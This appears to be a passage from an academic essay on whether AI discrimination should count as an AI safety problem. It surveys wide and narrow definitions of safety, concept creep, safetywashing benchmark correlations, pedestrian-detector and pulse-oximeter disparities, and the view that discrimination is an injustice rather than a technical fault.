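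Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also argue that people who study toxic language should follow interpretability research, and that people who study deception by AI should learn from work on misinformation.

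### What harm reduction leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the Safety Conception has limits. Questions about who should have power over AI, and what would make that power legitimate, are not naturally about reducing harm. Some work on explaining decisions isn't either. For example, researchers on "algorithmic recourse" look for ways to help people understand and perhaps challenge decisions that went against them. This can be valuable to a rejected applicant even if it never improves the system.

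They add that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. If the depot tool had treated the two groups equally, it would have passed about 80 women instead of 60, so about 20 women missed an interview. A safety researcher, in their sense, would try to stop this tool and later ones from marking women down. Deciding what the company owes those 20 or so women would mostly be other people's work.

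In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that safety research generally assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has occurred. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field. Some fairness research does this by asking whether anyone can measure fairness at all. So even the Safety Conception covers only part of the research on discrimination, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that the same project can belong to several disciplines.

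### Harm in the whole arrangement of people, rules and software

Researchers in system safety, the branch of engineering that Leveson helped found, reach a similar view of discrimination for different reasons. They hold that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the rules they work under, and that no component is safe or unsafe by itself. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied this idea to predictive policing, in which a model predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it.

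Developers can adjust such a model until its predictions meet some measure of fairness. But if the police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, officers using the model will still make more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. An engineer who examined only the software could not prevent this, so Dobbe would analyse the source of the data and the behaviour of the police as part of the system.

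Dobbe's other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were divorces and suicides. Dobbe says that algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income played a central part. But the government had also built the system without considering how a false accusation would affect a family or providing adequate ways to contest one. A fairer algorithm would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but the accused families would still have needed a way to appeal.

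Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drew lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) They share Leveson's view that many accidents happen while everything works as intended. One of their examples is the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. According to Kroll and colleagues, its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that predicting cost concealed it. They consider good scores on fairness tests necessary, but not enough to show that a system is safe.

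In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2020) dispute an influential 2016 definition of an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They compare this definition with real cases, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to identify her, but US investigators also faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review the test drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did.

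Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever trace such accidents to a technical malfunction. They base this on a handful of cases they chose themselves, and none of the main ones concerns discrimination. Their objection to the definition is more useful here. They argue that it assumes the designer means well, whereas some owners knowingly benefit from a system that harms other people. They therefore want affected communities to help set the safety requirements and to have a real chance to dissent.

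Face analysis shows most clearly how this view differs from the malfunction view. On the malfunction view, a lower error rate for darker-skinned women is a repair. But Dobbe (2025) points out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that malicious users can do more damage with accurate face recognition, since it lets them reliably marginalise the people it recognises. Dobbe, who was replying to the first International AI Safety Report, also objected to its treatment of bias as a malfunction that causes "unintended harm". Developers can often foresee such harm, though users may not.

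Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the same idea into three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The first covers the AI system and its parts, including whether its output repeats stereotypes. The second covers what happens when people use the system, and can reveal that it works worse for some groups of users. The third covers effects on society, such as a lasting disadvantage for those groups. Weidinger and colleagues also note that filters for toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some groups, so a safety measure may itself discriminate.

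Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this work as an example of the Engineering Conception, and they fear that an engineering community would neglect research on society. This criticism seems unfair to Weidinger and colleagues, and even more unfair to Dobbe, who complains that AI safety is too technical. It is more convincing when applied to the philosophy of power-seeking agents, to which system safety has less to contribute.

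A more damaging objection comes from within system safety. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) point out that safety engineers have to identify a risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms, such as racial discrimination across a society or the erosion of democracy, are often indirect and slow, and depend on politics and culture as well as software. Fearnley and colleagues think existing safety methods cannot deal with them. They would extend safety to cover psychological as well as physical harm, but leave other harms to "ethical AI".

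The objection is convincing for the erosion of democracy but much less so for the health algorithm, since Obermeyer and colleagues measured how many more Black patients a fairer programme would have selected. The boundary that Fearnley and colleagues propose also oddly treats brief frustration with a chatbot as a safety harm, though perhaps an acceptable one, but a lost interview as one only if it distresses the applicant. A woman whom the depot tool marks down may never find out.

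### The political versions

The wide view became prominent in politics in 2023, as governments began to set up AI safety programmes. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, observed in *Science* that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. In the article, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), they argued that a purely technical agenda was inadequate and that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. They thus include in safety some of the questions about power that Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave partly outside it.

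The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar case before the UK government's AI Safety Summit that November. In a piece for the institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, divided the harms that AI safety could cover into four groups:

- accidental harms, from systems that fail or act in unanticipated ways
- misuse harms, from people who use AI maliciously
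- supply chain harms, such as poor working conditions and damage to the environment
- structural harms, from changes to social, political and economic systems

They class discrimination in sifting job applications as an accidental harm, alongside crashes by self-driving cars. So even this very broad definition of safety still treats discrimination as a malfunction. If an employer wanted the depot tool's results, the harm to the women would not be accidental, and it is unclear which category it would then belong to.

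Davies and Birtwistle also warned that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system. That argument is weaker now that developers apply their frontier safety frameworks to released models, but it still holds for ordinary screening tools.

US Vice President Kamala Harris took the wide view in a speech in London the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that defining AI safety means addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a family when biased face recognition put a young father in prison. A White House background note, reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists bias and discrimination among the harms that the speech was meant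 to include in AI safety.

Some people who shared Harris's concern about present harms disliked the word "safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, compared Harris's speech with President Truman's attempt to advance racial equality through a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Chen follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this approach made lawful violence seem legitimate and reduced reform to better police procedure. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly leave campaigners with audits and reporting rules, but no way to challenge how companies use data and labour. The historical parallel is loose, but the fear is consistent with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's admission that much of the debate about power lies outside harm reduction.

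### Whether every discriminatory wrong is a harm

The wide view brings discrimination into safety by treating it as a harm. The usual test of harm is whether something leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. The depot tool, which rejects 240 of the 400 applicants, is a hard case for this test. A tool that treated men and women equally and passed the same number of people would also reject 240, but 20 more women and 20 fewer men would get interviews. If every lost interview is equally bad, the two tools do the same total harm.

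A defender of the wide view can reply that more is at stake than the interviews. If many employers buy the tool, the same women will be rejected repeatedly, which does more damage than the same number of rejections spread across different people. Discrimination may also humiliate the people who know about it. These harms are real, and researchers can study them. But the reply depends on facts about other employers and about what applicants know, and the depot tool seems objectionable before anybody has checked those facts.

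The defender could instead count unequal treatment as a harm in itself. The broad definition of loss in system safety allows this, because fair treatment is something that people value. It has a price, though. Someone then has to decide which treatment is unfair before she can say who has suffered harm, so the idea of harm no longer explains what is wrong with discrimination. (Whether a wrong can exist without any harm is a central question for the injustice view.)

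Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't need to settle whether discrimination always leaves someone worse off, because their definition requires only that research aims to reduce harm, and research against discrimination usually does. But someone still has to choose what to compare the system with, because the word "safety" alone doesn't determine this. The depot tool learned from managers who seldom hired people with gaps in employment, and it may discriminate slightly less than they did. It would then reduce harm compared with the managers, but it still harms women compared with a fair procedure.

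### Ranking unlike harms

In the Safe Scenario, somebody has to compare projects that prevent very different harms, such as lost interviews, leaked medical records and a small chance of a man-made pandemic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The shared labels make the ratings easier to read, but they don't determine how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

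The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, as MIT acknowledges. Discrimination is often this kind of harm, because a hundred unexplained rejections may keep somebody out of an occupation even though each one hardly registers as an incident.

Harms can still be ranked despite these difficulties. Health services have to choose between hip replacements and cancer drugs, and they do it with rough, widely criticised measures. The problem would also remain if the fields were separate, because a government that funds both still has to decide how much each one gets.

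A precise common scale could be worse for research on discrimination. If funders multiplied the size of each harm by its probability, a project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, given that about eight billion people are alive. Few studies of hiring tools could match that. Funders might reasonably distrust such tiny probabilities, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have to accept the result if the estimates were sound. Their definition counts research on discrimination as safety research but does not guarantee it funding.

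### One field or several

On the wide view, AI safety covers harms as different as pollution from data centres, the use of artists' work without consent, racist hiring software and human extinction. Breadth alone need not be a problem, since medicine covers everything from surgery to preventing epidemics, and nobody thinks surgeons and epidemiologists should share all their methods. But doctors broadly agree on what belongs to medicine, while supporters of a wide definition of AI safety disagree about what it includes. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly include. Fearnley and Habli's account of "concept creep" suggests how social injustice and existential risk both came to be called safety issues, as separate additions to the engineering sense of the word.

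Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can share loosely without agreeing on a definition. California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, mainly covered mass casualties and huge financial losses, while the White House blueprint covered discrimination. Wang notes that a model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. A loosely shared concept can hold a political coalition together, but it does not provide the unifying explanation that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want from it.

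Their argument for unity also fits some systems better than others. In a language model, hate speech and bomb-making instructions have a common source, and the same methods may reduce both. The depot tool has little in common with either. An auditor of that tool would learn a great deal from a labour economist and probably nothing from a theorist of power-seeking agents. The economist and the theorist could still usefully advise the same parliamentary committee without belonging to the same field.

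## The view that safety should stay narrow

Some people think the study of hiring tools and the study of power-seeking agents have so little in common that they should have different names. On this narrow view, "safety" should mean preventing injury, or preventing catastrophe, and discrimination should have its own name, experts and institutions. People who hold this view can still think discrimination is a serious problem, because a problem's seriousness doesn't determine which field should handle it.

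They might add that a safety engineer could do little for the women the depot tool marked down. Those women need someone who understands employment law and a regulator who can demand the company's records.

### Two camps with different boundaries

Two groups hold this view. Safety scientists, who study accidents in industries such as transport and nuclear power, limit safety to harm to people's health, property and the environment. Researchers on frontier risk limit it to catastrophe. A warehouse robot that breaks a worker's arm is clearly a safety failure to safety scientists, but the harm is far too small to count as one for frontier-risk researchers.

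Safety scientists worry mainly about methods, as Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues do when they leave most social harms to "ethical AI". System-safety engineers also distinguish harms by intent. Habli explains that they treat unintended harm as an accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. An automated literacy test would therefore be an odd case for a safety engineer, since its owners meant to keep people from voting.

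Not every safety scientist holds the narrow view, though. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering social bias as well as physical accidents while building on the specialist methods of safety-critical industries. Those methods control physical and psychological harm, and it is less clear what they would add to the study of a biased hiring tool.

### The dispute in Semafor

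Frontier-risk researchers are more concerned with keeping different problems apart. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of stopping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, said more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

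Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they might be broadening the words for anti-extinction work in order to kill it. The article gives no evidence for this, and the guess doesn't fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose wide definition explicitly includes catastrophic risk.

Albergotti also supports a narrow label, but regards today's AI as a set of automation tools, not a threat to the human species. Albergotti argues that no single agency or profession could attend to every effect of AI. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers from physical harm, and the article asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain redundant workers and reduce carbon emissions.

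The comparison is a good one, partly because the United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress did not have to call discrimination a safety hazard to forbid it. But the two subjects overlap even at OSHA, since a harness that doesn't fit women is dangerous and may also be discriminatory. In December 2024, after long-standing complaints that standard sizes of protective equipment often did not fit women, OSHA issued a rule requiring construction employers to provide equipment that fits each worker.

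Albergotti also makes a political argument. If work on bioweapons and work on the diversity of AI-generated images are both called "AI safety", disputes about the images may damage the work on bioweapons. Someone at a White House advisory committee meeting told Semafor of a similar worry, that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Keeping the label narrow may be sound tactics, but the same argument would apply equally to extinction risk if that became a partisan issue.

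John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, had made a related complaint a few months earlier about the joint declaration that governments issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In comments from the University of Oxford (2023), he objected that it stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". If he is right, people can no longer tell from the word "safe" which of those values a system respects. However, the declaration is less consistent than he suggests, since one passage lists safety alongside fairness and bias mitigation as if they were separate.

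### Concept creep

Both complaints depend on the claim that "safety" once had a narrower meaning. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was a term used by a small group worried about catastrophe, and that researchers studying bias saw themselves as working in a separate field. Alondra Nelson disputed this history, telling Semafor that academic researchers, and later technology companies' trust-and-safety teams, had always defined safety broadly and that the UK government tried to narrow the definition.

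Fearnley and Habli offer a third history in their paper on concept creep, a term they take from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. It crept horizontally when people began to apply it to adults at work, and vertically when they applied it to single or unintended acts.

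Fearnley and Habli measure creep in the meaning of "safety" from the safety scientists' definition. They start there because much AI safety research grew out of this tradition, the meaning is fairly settled within it, and industrial standards use the definition, including the one for electronic systems in cars. They argue that "safety" has crept vertically to include milder harms, such as the diminished wellbeing of people who spend too long on social media, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. They place algorithmic bias in hiring, lending and criminal justice among the horizontal additions. They say safety scientists treated injustice as a secondary concern.

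Yudkowsky could fairly reply that killing everyone harms human health on any definition. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of people's capacity to create meaning, which safety engineers did not traditionally consider. But the larger difficulty is that the amount of creep depends on the starting date, and by Nelson's history there has been hardly any. None of the three histories can settle what "safety" ought to mean, because a word may be more useful for having changed.

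Fearnley and Habli see two main benefits in the wider meaning of safety. People who assess more kinds of risk are more likely to notice how one harm contributes to another. They may also write better safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers can leave the meaning of safety unstated when everybody assumes it means avoiding physical injury, but a wider meaning requires them to explain which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

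Defining safety broadly causes quarrels between factions, overloads the discipline and makes the concept vague. Blurred boundaries can also make it harder to decide who is responsible for preventing a harm or answering for it afterwards.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change has been progress. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, and that keeping the old definition could leave real harms unaddressed. They advise people to state which conception they are using. This is sensible advice, but it would not help a minister with one safety institute to fund decide what its staff should work on.

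### Safetywashing

A vague concept of safety may also make it easier for companies to exaggerate their progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general capability gains as safety gains. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores better on a supposed safety test, and announce that its AI has become safer.

To find out which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the statistical component that explained the most variation between models, about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the researchers counted anything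 below 40% as low.

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions.

These results seem to favour a narrow definition, since a company has more opportunities for safetywashing when more things count as safety. But most of the bias tests had low correlations with general capabilities. The correlation was 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs, which measures stereotyping, and 33.2% for Discrim-Eval, which looks for differences between groups in decisions such as approving a loan or an organ transplant. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, and alignment is much closer than stereotyping to what frontier-risk researchers mean by safety.

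A test called BBQ illustrates how the mistake can happen. Some of its questions describe a situation without enough information to answer, so a model that picks one of the people anyway may be relying on a stereotype. More capable models tended to do somewhat worse on these questions (a correlation of −37.3%). Another set of questions supplies the missing information, which makes it largely a reading test, and more capable models tended to do better on it (a correlation of 76.8%). The test's creators included the second set only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on it as evidence of safety.

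A low correlation does not make a test good, as the study points out. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may differ for current ones. Still, safetywashing is a reason to stop using tests that a company can pass by training a larger model. Most of the bias tests in the study were not of that kind, so safetywashing is a poor reason to exclude discrimination from safety.

### Pedestrian detectors

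The narrow view is easiest to defend for hiring tools and loans, where nobody is physically injured, and harder to defend for machines that injure some groups more than others. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warned that self-driving cars might allocate more risk to some groups of road users, and described this as both a safety issue and a discrimination issue.

There is some evidence for the warning. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in pictures from a car's camera. They used 8,311 street images, most of which they labelled themselves for the apparent age and sex of the people shown. A detector found a person if the box it drew overlapped sufficiently with the person's real position. The average miss rates, from the revised version of the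 paper, were as follows:

| Group | Overall | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the gap was large. Better detectors missed fewer people of every age but did not close the gap. One of the best missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. The difference in miss rates between women and men was statistically significant only at night.

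The paper's original title is misleading about skin tone. In the first version, Li and colleagues reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often. They changed the title after their revised figures showed that, on average, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people about half a point more often, a difference that was not significant. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a later study of how pose and obstruction affect detection, still cites earlier evidence of a higher miss rate for darker skin, so the question remains open. It also cites a separate finding that detectors miss children more often.

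These miss rates are for single images and don't translate directly into collision rates, because a real car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car often has radar or laser sensors as well. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because small objects are hard to detect. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make children any safer. If a car hits a child because it did not detect her, that is a safety failure even on the strictest definition safety scientists use. A definition limited to catastrophe would exclude it, which is a good reason not to let frontier-risk researchers alone decide what "safety" means.

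Even so, the strict definition covers the injury but not the inequality. A detector that missed 44% of adults as well as 44% of children would treat the two groups equally, but it would be more dangerous than one that missed fewer adults. A safety engineer wants fewer misses, and she compares groups mainly to find where the misses occur. She may also ask, as Habli recommends, to whom a risk is unacceptable. This would not be new to safety engineering, since toy safety standards are already written with special attention to children.

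### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is much simpler and need not contain any AI, but doctors have studied its errors in far more detail. It clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the finger absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading less accurate for people with darker skin.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to Covid patients for use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples taken at almost the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. Depending on the model, the readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients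 with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

A difference of one point can matter because patients act on thresholds. Patients at home were advised to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When a patient's true level was 92% or below, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. Martin and colleagues warn that such errors can delay or prevent life-saving treatment. Their patients were all on ventilators, so the size of the error could differ for people at home.

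The same problem may affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics often count only the interruptions that lower the oxygen reading by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital system, of two large groups of patients. Under a 4% criterion, the proportion of interruptions that counted was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group, and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored the interruptions by heart rate instead, they found no comparable difference. They want measurements that are accurate for everybody rather than separate diagnostic thresholds for each race, which would be a kind of disparate treatment.

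All of this fits the ordinary meaning of "safety", and a safety regulator has always been responsible for it. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

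The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposed updated recommendations for testing and labelling, which will not be binding even when final. The FDA also offered a review, generally within 30 days, to manufacturers who can show that an existing device performs comparably across skin tones and needs only a new label. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, while guidance on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier.

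### The reply about attention and money

Critics of the narrow view reply that governments and companies spend money on "safety", so leaving discrimination out of the definition will move attention and money away from it. Fearnley and Habli agree that the boundaries of a discipline affect which risks get priority and how funders allocate money, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue much the same. Yudkowsky fears instead that a wide label will take resources away from preventing extinction.

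Both are empirical claims about how funders, companies and governments behave, so no definition of safety can show that either is true. A narrow label would hurt work on discrimination if ministers funded little besides what counted as safety. It might do no harm if that work had a secure budget elsewhere, as Albergotti's comparison with workplace regulation suggests it could. The oximeters are a reason to doubt that the label matters much by itself, since they are still not fixed after more than a decade under a safety regulator. But they are a single case, and better evidence would be what happened to budgets and staff when institutions changed their definition of safety.

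## The view that discrimination is an injustice, not a fault

More money and staff would not help much if they went towards repairing the wrong thing. People who hold the injustice view fear that this will happen whenever funders and engineers treat discrimination as a technical defect. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many discriminatory systems faithfully reproduce the unequal institutions that supply their data and use their results.
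2. A fault is a departure from normal working.
3. In an unequal institution, unequal results are part of normal working.
4. So the discriminatory results of these systems are not faults.
5. Anyone who calls them faults will try to restore normal working, when it is the normal working that needs to change.

The depot tool seems to fit this view. The company's managers seldom hired people with gaps in employment, and the tool learned to do the same. If the supplier deleted the gaps from the data, the tool would improve, but the same managers would still conduct the interviews.

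Step 2 is open to dispute, because "normal" can mean usual or correct. A car that stalls every morning is behaving as usual but is still faulty. Dependability engineers judge a system by its purpose, not its usual behaviour, so they can call a regular result a failure. The argument works better against people who see discrimination as an occasional lapse in an otherwise sound system.

### The word "glitch"

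People who treat discrimination as a fault often call it a "glitch". Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, objects in *Splitting the Cookie* that a glitch is unexpected, temporary, inconsequential and fixable. She thinks that the biases in technology are structural and that no quick code update can remove them.

One of Broussard's examples is an automatic soap dispenser in a 2017 video. It gives soap to a light-skinned man but not to a dark-skinned man, Chukwuemeka Afigbo, until he holds a white paper towel under the sensor. Broussard doubts that the developers meant any harm. She suspects that they were light-skinned and tested the dispenser on their own hands.

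She traces the problem to photographic film. Kodak used "Shirley cards", pictures of a light-skinned white woman, to tune the machines in photo labs, and until the 1970s dark skin looked muddy in the prints. Kodak added a wider range of skin tones after furniture manufacturers complained that walnut and mahogany also looked muddy.

The soap dispenser is a plain malfunction, since nobody wants one that fails for some customers. The Kodak story supports the injustice view better. For decades the company counted a print as correct if a white woman looked right in it, and it changed that standard only when it risked losing corporate clients. An engineer can fix a sensor without knowing this history, but it would help her guess which other products have the same problem.

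The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) regards glitches as "a form of evidence, illuminating underlying flaws in a corrupted system". *Default Discrimination* describes a driver in Brooklyn whom Google Maps told to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", a street named after Malcolm X. Programmers had worked hard to make computers read Roman numerals, so by a narrow technical standard the software had succeeded.

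Benjamin compares them with the 2014 outcry over a recording of racist remarks by Donald Sterling, who owned the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team. The Department of Justice had already sued him for housing discrimination, but in 2009, during that case, a local civil-rights group gave him a lifetime achievement award. People condemned his remarks after overlooking his business practices, and she thinks they make the same mistake about software when they treat each racist result as an isolated glitch.

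The street name is weak evidence for so large a claim. Benjamin calls it a form of "digital gentrification", which is a lot to conclude from one misread letter. Her discussion of crime prediction is much stronger. It concerns the feedback loop between patrols and arrest records that Dobbe describes, here in Black neighbourhoods. Many people who want fair predictions check them against the recorded crime rate. Benjamin replies that a prediction can match that rate and still be unjust, because selective policing helped to produce the rate. She calls such a system "accurately rigged". An engineer who made it more accurate by that measure would only make it copy the policing more closely. (This applies best to offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for them, and less well to murder.)

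Benjamin also draws on Safiya Noble, an information scholar who studied Google's results for "black girls". In 2011 the first result was a pornographic site. Noble argued that this came from Google's business model rather than a glitch, because Google makes its money from advertising and the pornography industry can spend heavily on being found. By August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer came first for that phrase, but Noble found that searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced it.

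By 2019 the original phrase brought up pictures of the founders of Black Girls Code and the #MeToo movement. Benjamin concludes that Google had always been technically able to make this change but had lacked the awareness and the incentive. She adds that nobody needs to wait for a social utopia before expecting companies to act. So she accepts repairs but objects to the idea that they are enough.

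### Taking a model out of its setting

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, which they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this makes much research on fairness ineffective. In their view, fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, so calling a piece of software fair by itself is a category error.

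Their main example is a tool that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supplier might guarantee that its recommendations differ little by race, but the judge makes the decision. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 60 of 100 Black defendants and 60 of 100 white defendants. If a judge follows the recommendation for all 60 white defendants but only 45 of the 60 Black defendants, the tool still meets the guarantee, but this doesn't help the other 15 Black defendants it recommended releasing.

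Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the "framing trap", because the developers have left the judge out of the frame. They describe four others:

- the portability trap: moving a tool into a social setting it does not suit, perhaps only from one court district to another
- the formalism trap: taking a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness
- the ripple effect trap: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it
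- the solutionism trap: failing to consider that the best solution may involve no technology

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" illustrates the formalism trap with dismissals. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for a different reason may not be. The outcome is the same, so a measure of outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. The paper's example of a ripple effect comes from sentencing. Courts punish people for at least seven reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score concerns only how dangerous someone is. Judges who see the score every day may come to give danger more weight than the other reasons.

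As for solutionism, developers who start from a tool and gradually consider more of its context are never prompted to ask whether they should build it. Valença and de Souza Santos report that humanities scholars call for "ethical refusal", which means asking that question before any work begins.

System-safety engineers say something very similar about safety. In Leveson's example, a gun is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, and Selbst and colleagues say the same of fairness. Their criticism therefore applies to engineers who test a model in isolation, but not to those who study the whole system of people, rules and software. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which applies the five traps to several fields of AI research, says that AI safety considers ripple effects to some extent, though in a narrowly formal way.

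"Category error" also seems too strong. A mechanic who finds worn brakes knows something about the car's safety before she sees the road. Similarly, anyone who knows that a face-analysis product mislabels a third of darker-skinned women has good reason to expect unfair treatment wherever people use it. Selbst and colleagues propose the fairly modest remedy of analysing at least one social element, such as the judge, together with the technical one, such as the score.

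A correct technical explanation of bias can also shift responsibility away from developers. In 2020 a system for sharpening blurred photographs turned one of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, explained that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that developers can use such explanations to place the source of the bias outside AI, and so outside their own concern. He also insists that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. For instance, developers could remove every racial disparity from a police force's software without changing how its officers behave.

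### Wrongs without harm

Supporters of the injustice view also have a philosophical argument that doesn't depend on where discrimination comes from. They argue that discrimination can wrong a person who loses nothing by it, so neither harm nor malfunction can fully explain why it is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this idea with a case called "Harmless Termination". A man fires a woman because she is a woman, and she soon finds a better-paid job. He convincingly blames her performance and nobody ever learns his real motive, so she is not humiliated by it and the dismissal does not worsen the position of women in general. Most people would still say he wronged her.

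Philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does have several replies. They can say that the man did nothing impermissible and merely showed a bad character, or that losing the first job was itself a harm, even though she ended up better off. But every act of discrimination involves some disadvantage, so the second reply makes all discrimination wrong by definition, including cases many people would accept. They can also say that he frustrated her reasonable wish not to suffer discrimination, but they then have to explain, without mentioning harm, why the wish is reasonable.

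The most practical reply is that everyone does better under a rule that forbids discrimination in all cases, because discrimination usually does harm and people who judged for themselves whether theirs was harmless would often be mistaken. This is a good reason to have a law, but it explains the woman's complaint less convincingly, since her complaint is surely that he wronged her and not that he broke a useful rule.

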